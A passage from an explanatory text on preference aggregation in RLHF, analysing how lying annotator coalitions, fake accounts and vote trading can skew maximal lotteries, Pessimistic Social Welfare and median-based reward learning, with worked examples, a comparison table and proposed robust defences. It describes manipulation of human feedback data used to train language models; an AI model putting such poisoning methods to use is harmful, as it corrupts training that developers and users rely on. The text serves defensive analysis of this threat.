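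The computed version doesn't protect against a coalition that lies, because it treats each group's margins as correct. It can even give fake accounts more influence. Suppose 1,000 honest annotators prefer a to t by 80 to 20, and an attacker opens 20 accounts that form a separate group and always choose t. With ρ = 1, the lottery has to allow for a population made up entirely of the fake group, so t gets probability 0.625. With ρ = 0.05, a keeps probability 1 (own calculation). On LMArena, annotators choose their own group through the language of their prompts, so an attacker could create such a group by writing in a rare language.

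The general definition allows a defence against lies. If a coalition is at most a share e of the annotators, every true margin is within 2e of the reported one. The developer can use the set of all margin tables within that bound, and the lottery is still the solution of a linear program (own derivation). The earlier hedge between two responses with an uncertain majority uses the same idea.

The table compares this version (e = 0.05) with the other rules. In the near-tie, 150 of the 3,000 annotators bury the winner a to promote t. The last two columns give the honest policy's win rate against the Condorcet winner, first in the near-tie and then in the population with one shared second choice (own calculations).

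| Rule | Probability of t, honest | Probability of t after 150 lies | Win rate, near-tie | Win rate, shared second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Worst-share rule | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.495 | 0.255 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.495 | 0.015 |
| Robust lottery, e = 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.496 | 0.500 |

The robust lottery spreads its probability only when the leads are small enough for the coalition to have faked them. This cuts the coalition's gain from 0.80 to 0.12 in the near-tie and has no downside when the winner leads by 99 to 1. But the developer has to guess e, and a coalition larger than the guess could still reverse a majority that was assumed to be safe.

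### Making honesty the best policy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies whether a labeler can gain by lying. Each labeler has a personal reward function, a weighted sum of known features of the responses, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward. The existing method Pessimistic Social Welfare fits a reward function for each labeler and maximises their average, using cautious estimates. The paper proves that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value of the policy this method learns.

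The proof uses an example with two answers, illustrated here with our own numbers. Suppose 100 of 101 labelers value answer a at just under 0.01 each and answer b at 0, while the last labeler values b slightly and a not at all. The last labeler labels as if she cared strongly about a feature of b that nobody really values. Her apparent reward for b then slightly exceeds the others' combined reward for a, so the method chooses b and nearly all the value is lost.

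The result depends on the other labelers having very weak preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler who values a at 0.01 more than b chooses a only 50.25 percent of the time. The average loss is about 0.01 per labeler, on a scale where one labeler could report a reward of 1. A Nash policy is no safer in this case. If the strategic labeler always marks b as better, the pooled share for a falls from 50.2 to 49.8 percent and the policy switches to b (own calculations). The example is therefore another near-tie, in which the loss is very large in relative terms but small in absolute terms.

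The paper proves that with k labelers, a strategyproof method, which fully protects against manipulation, can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward. This is because such a method can only follow individual labelers' first choices, choose between two fixed responses, or randomise among these options. If every labeler has a different favourite but they all share a second choice that they like almost as much, the method will rarely choose it.

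The paper proposes a method that is approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a reward function to each labeler's comparisons and calculate a range of plausible weights around it.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers instead of the average, allowing for every combination of plausible weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

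A labeler gains nothing by exaggerating when the rule takes the median of the reported weights. If five labelers give a feature the weights −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the median is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the last labeler reports 100. If that labeler reports a negative weight instead, the median falls to 0.1, further from the 0.6 they want.

The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others, and that each labeler's comparisons are informative about every possible policy. Under these strong assumptions, with d features and n comparisons per labeler, a labeler can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying, so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

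The loss in average reward is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and differences in how informative the data is. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, or eight times as many in total (own calculation). The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how large these losses would be for a language model.

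Even under these assumptions, the guarantee covers only one labeler at a time. When the estimates are exact, the policy depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, which amounts to a majority vote on every feature. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ordinary RLHF approaches a similar issue-by-issue vote that is strategyproof, and the difference between the two shrinks exponentially as labelers answer more consistently.

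Coalitions can manipulate such votes by trading them. Suppose three labelers judge answers by length, formality and humour, and the policy can set each feature to +1 or −1. Each labeler gives a different feature a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of −1. If all three are honest, every median is −1, so the policy sets every feature to −1 and each labeler's reward is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. If two labelers agree to support each other's preferred feature, both features go to +1 and each of these labelers gets 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. The third labeler's reward falls to −5 (own calculation).
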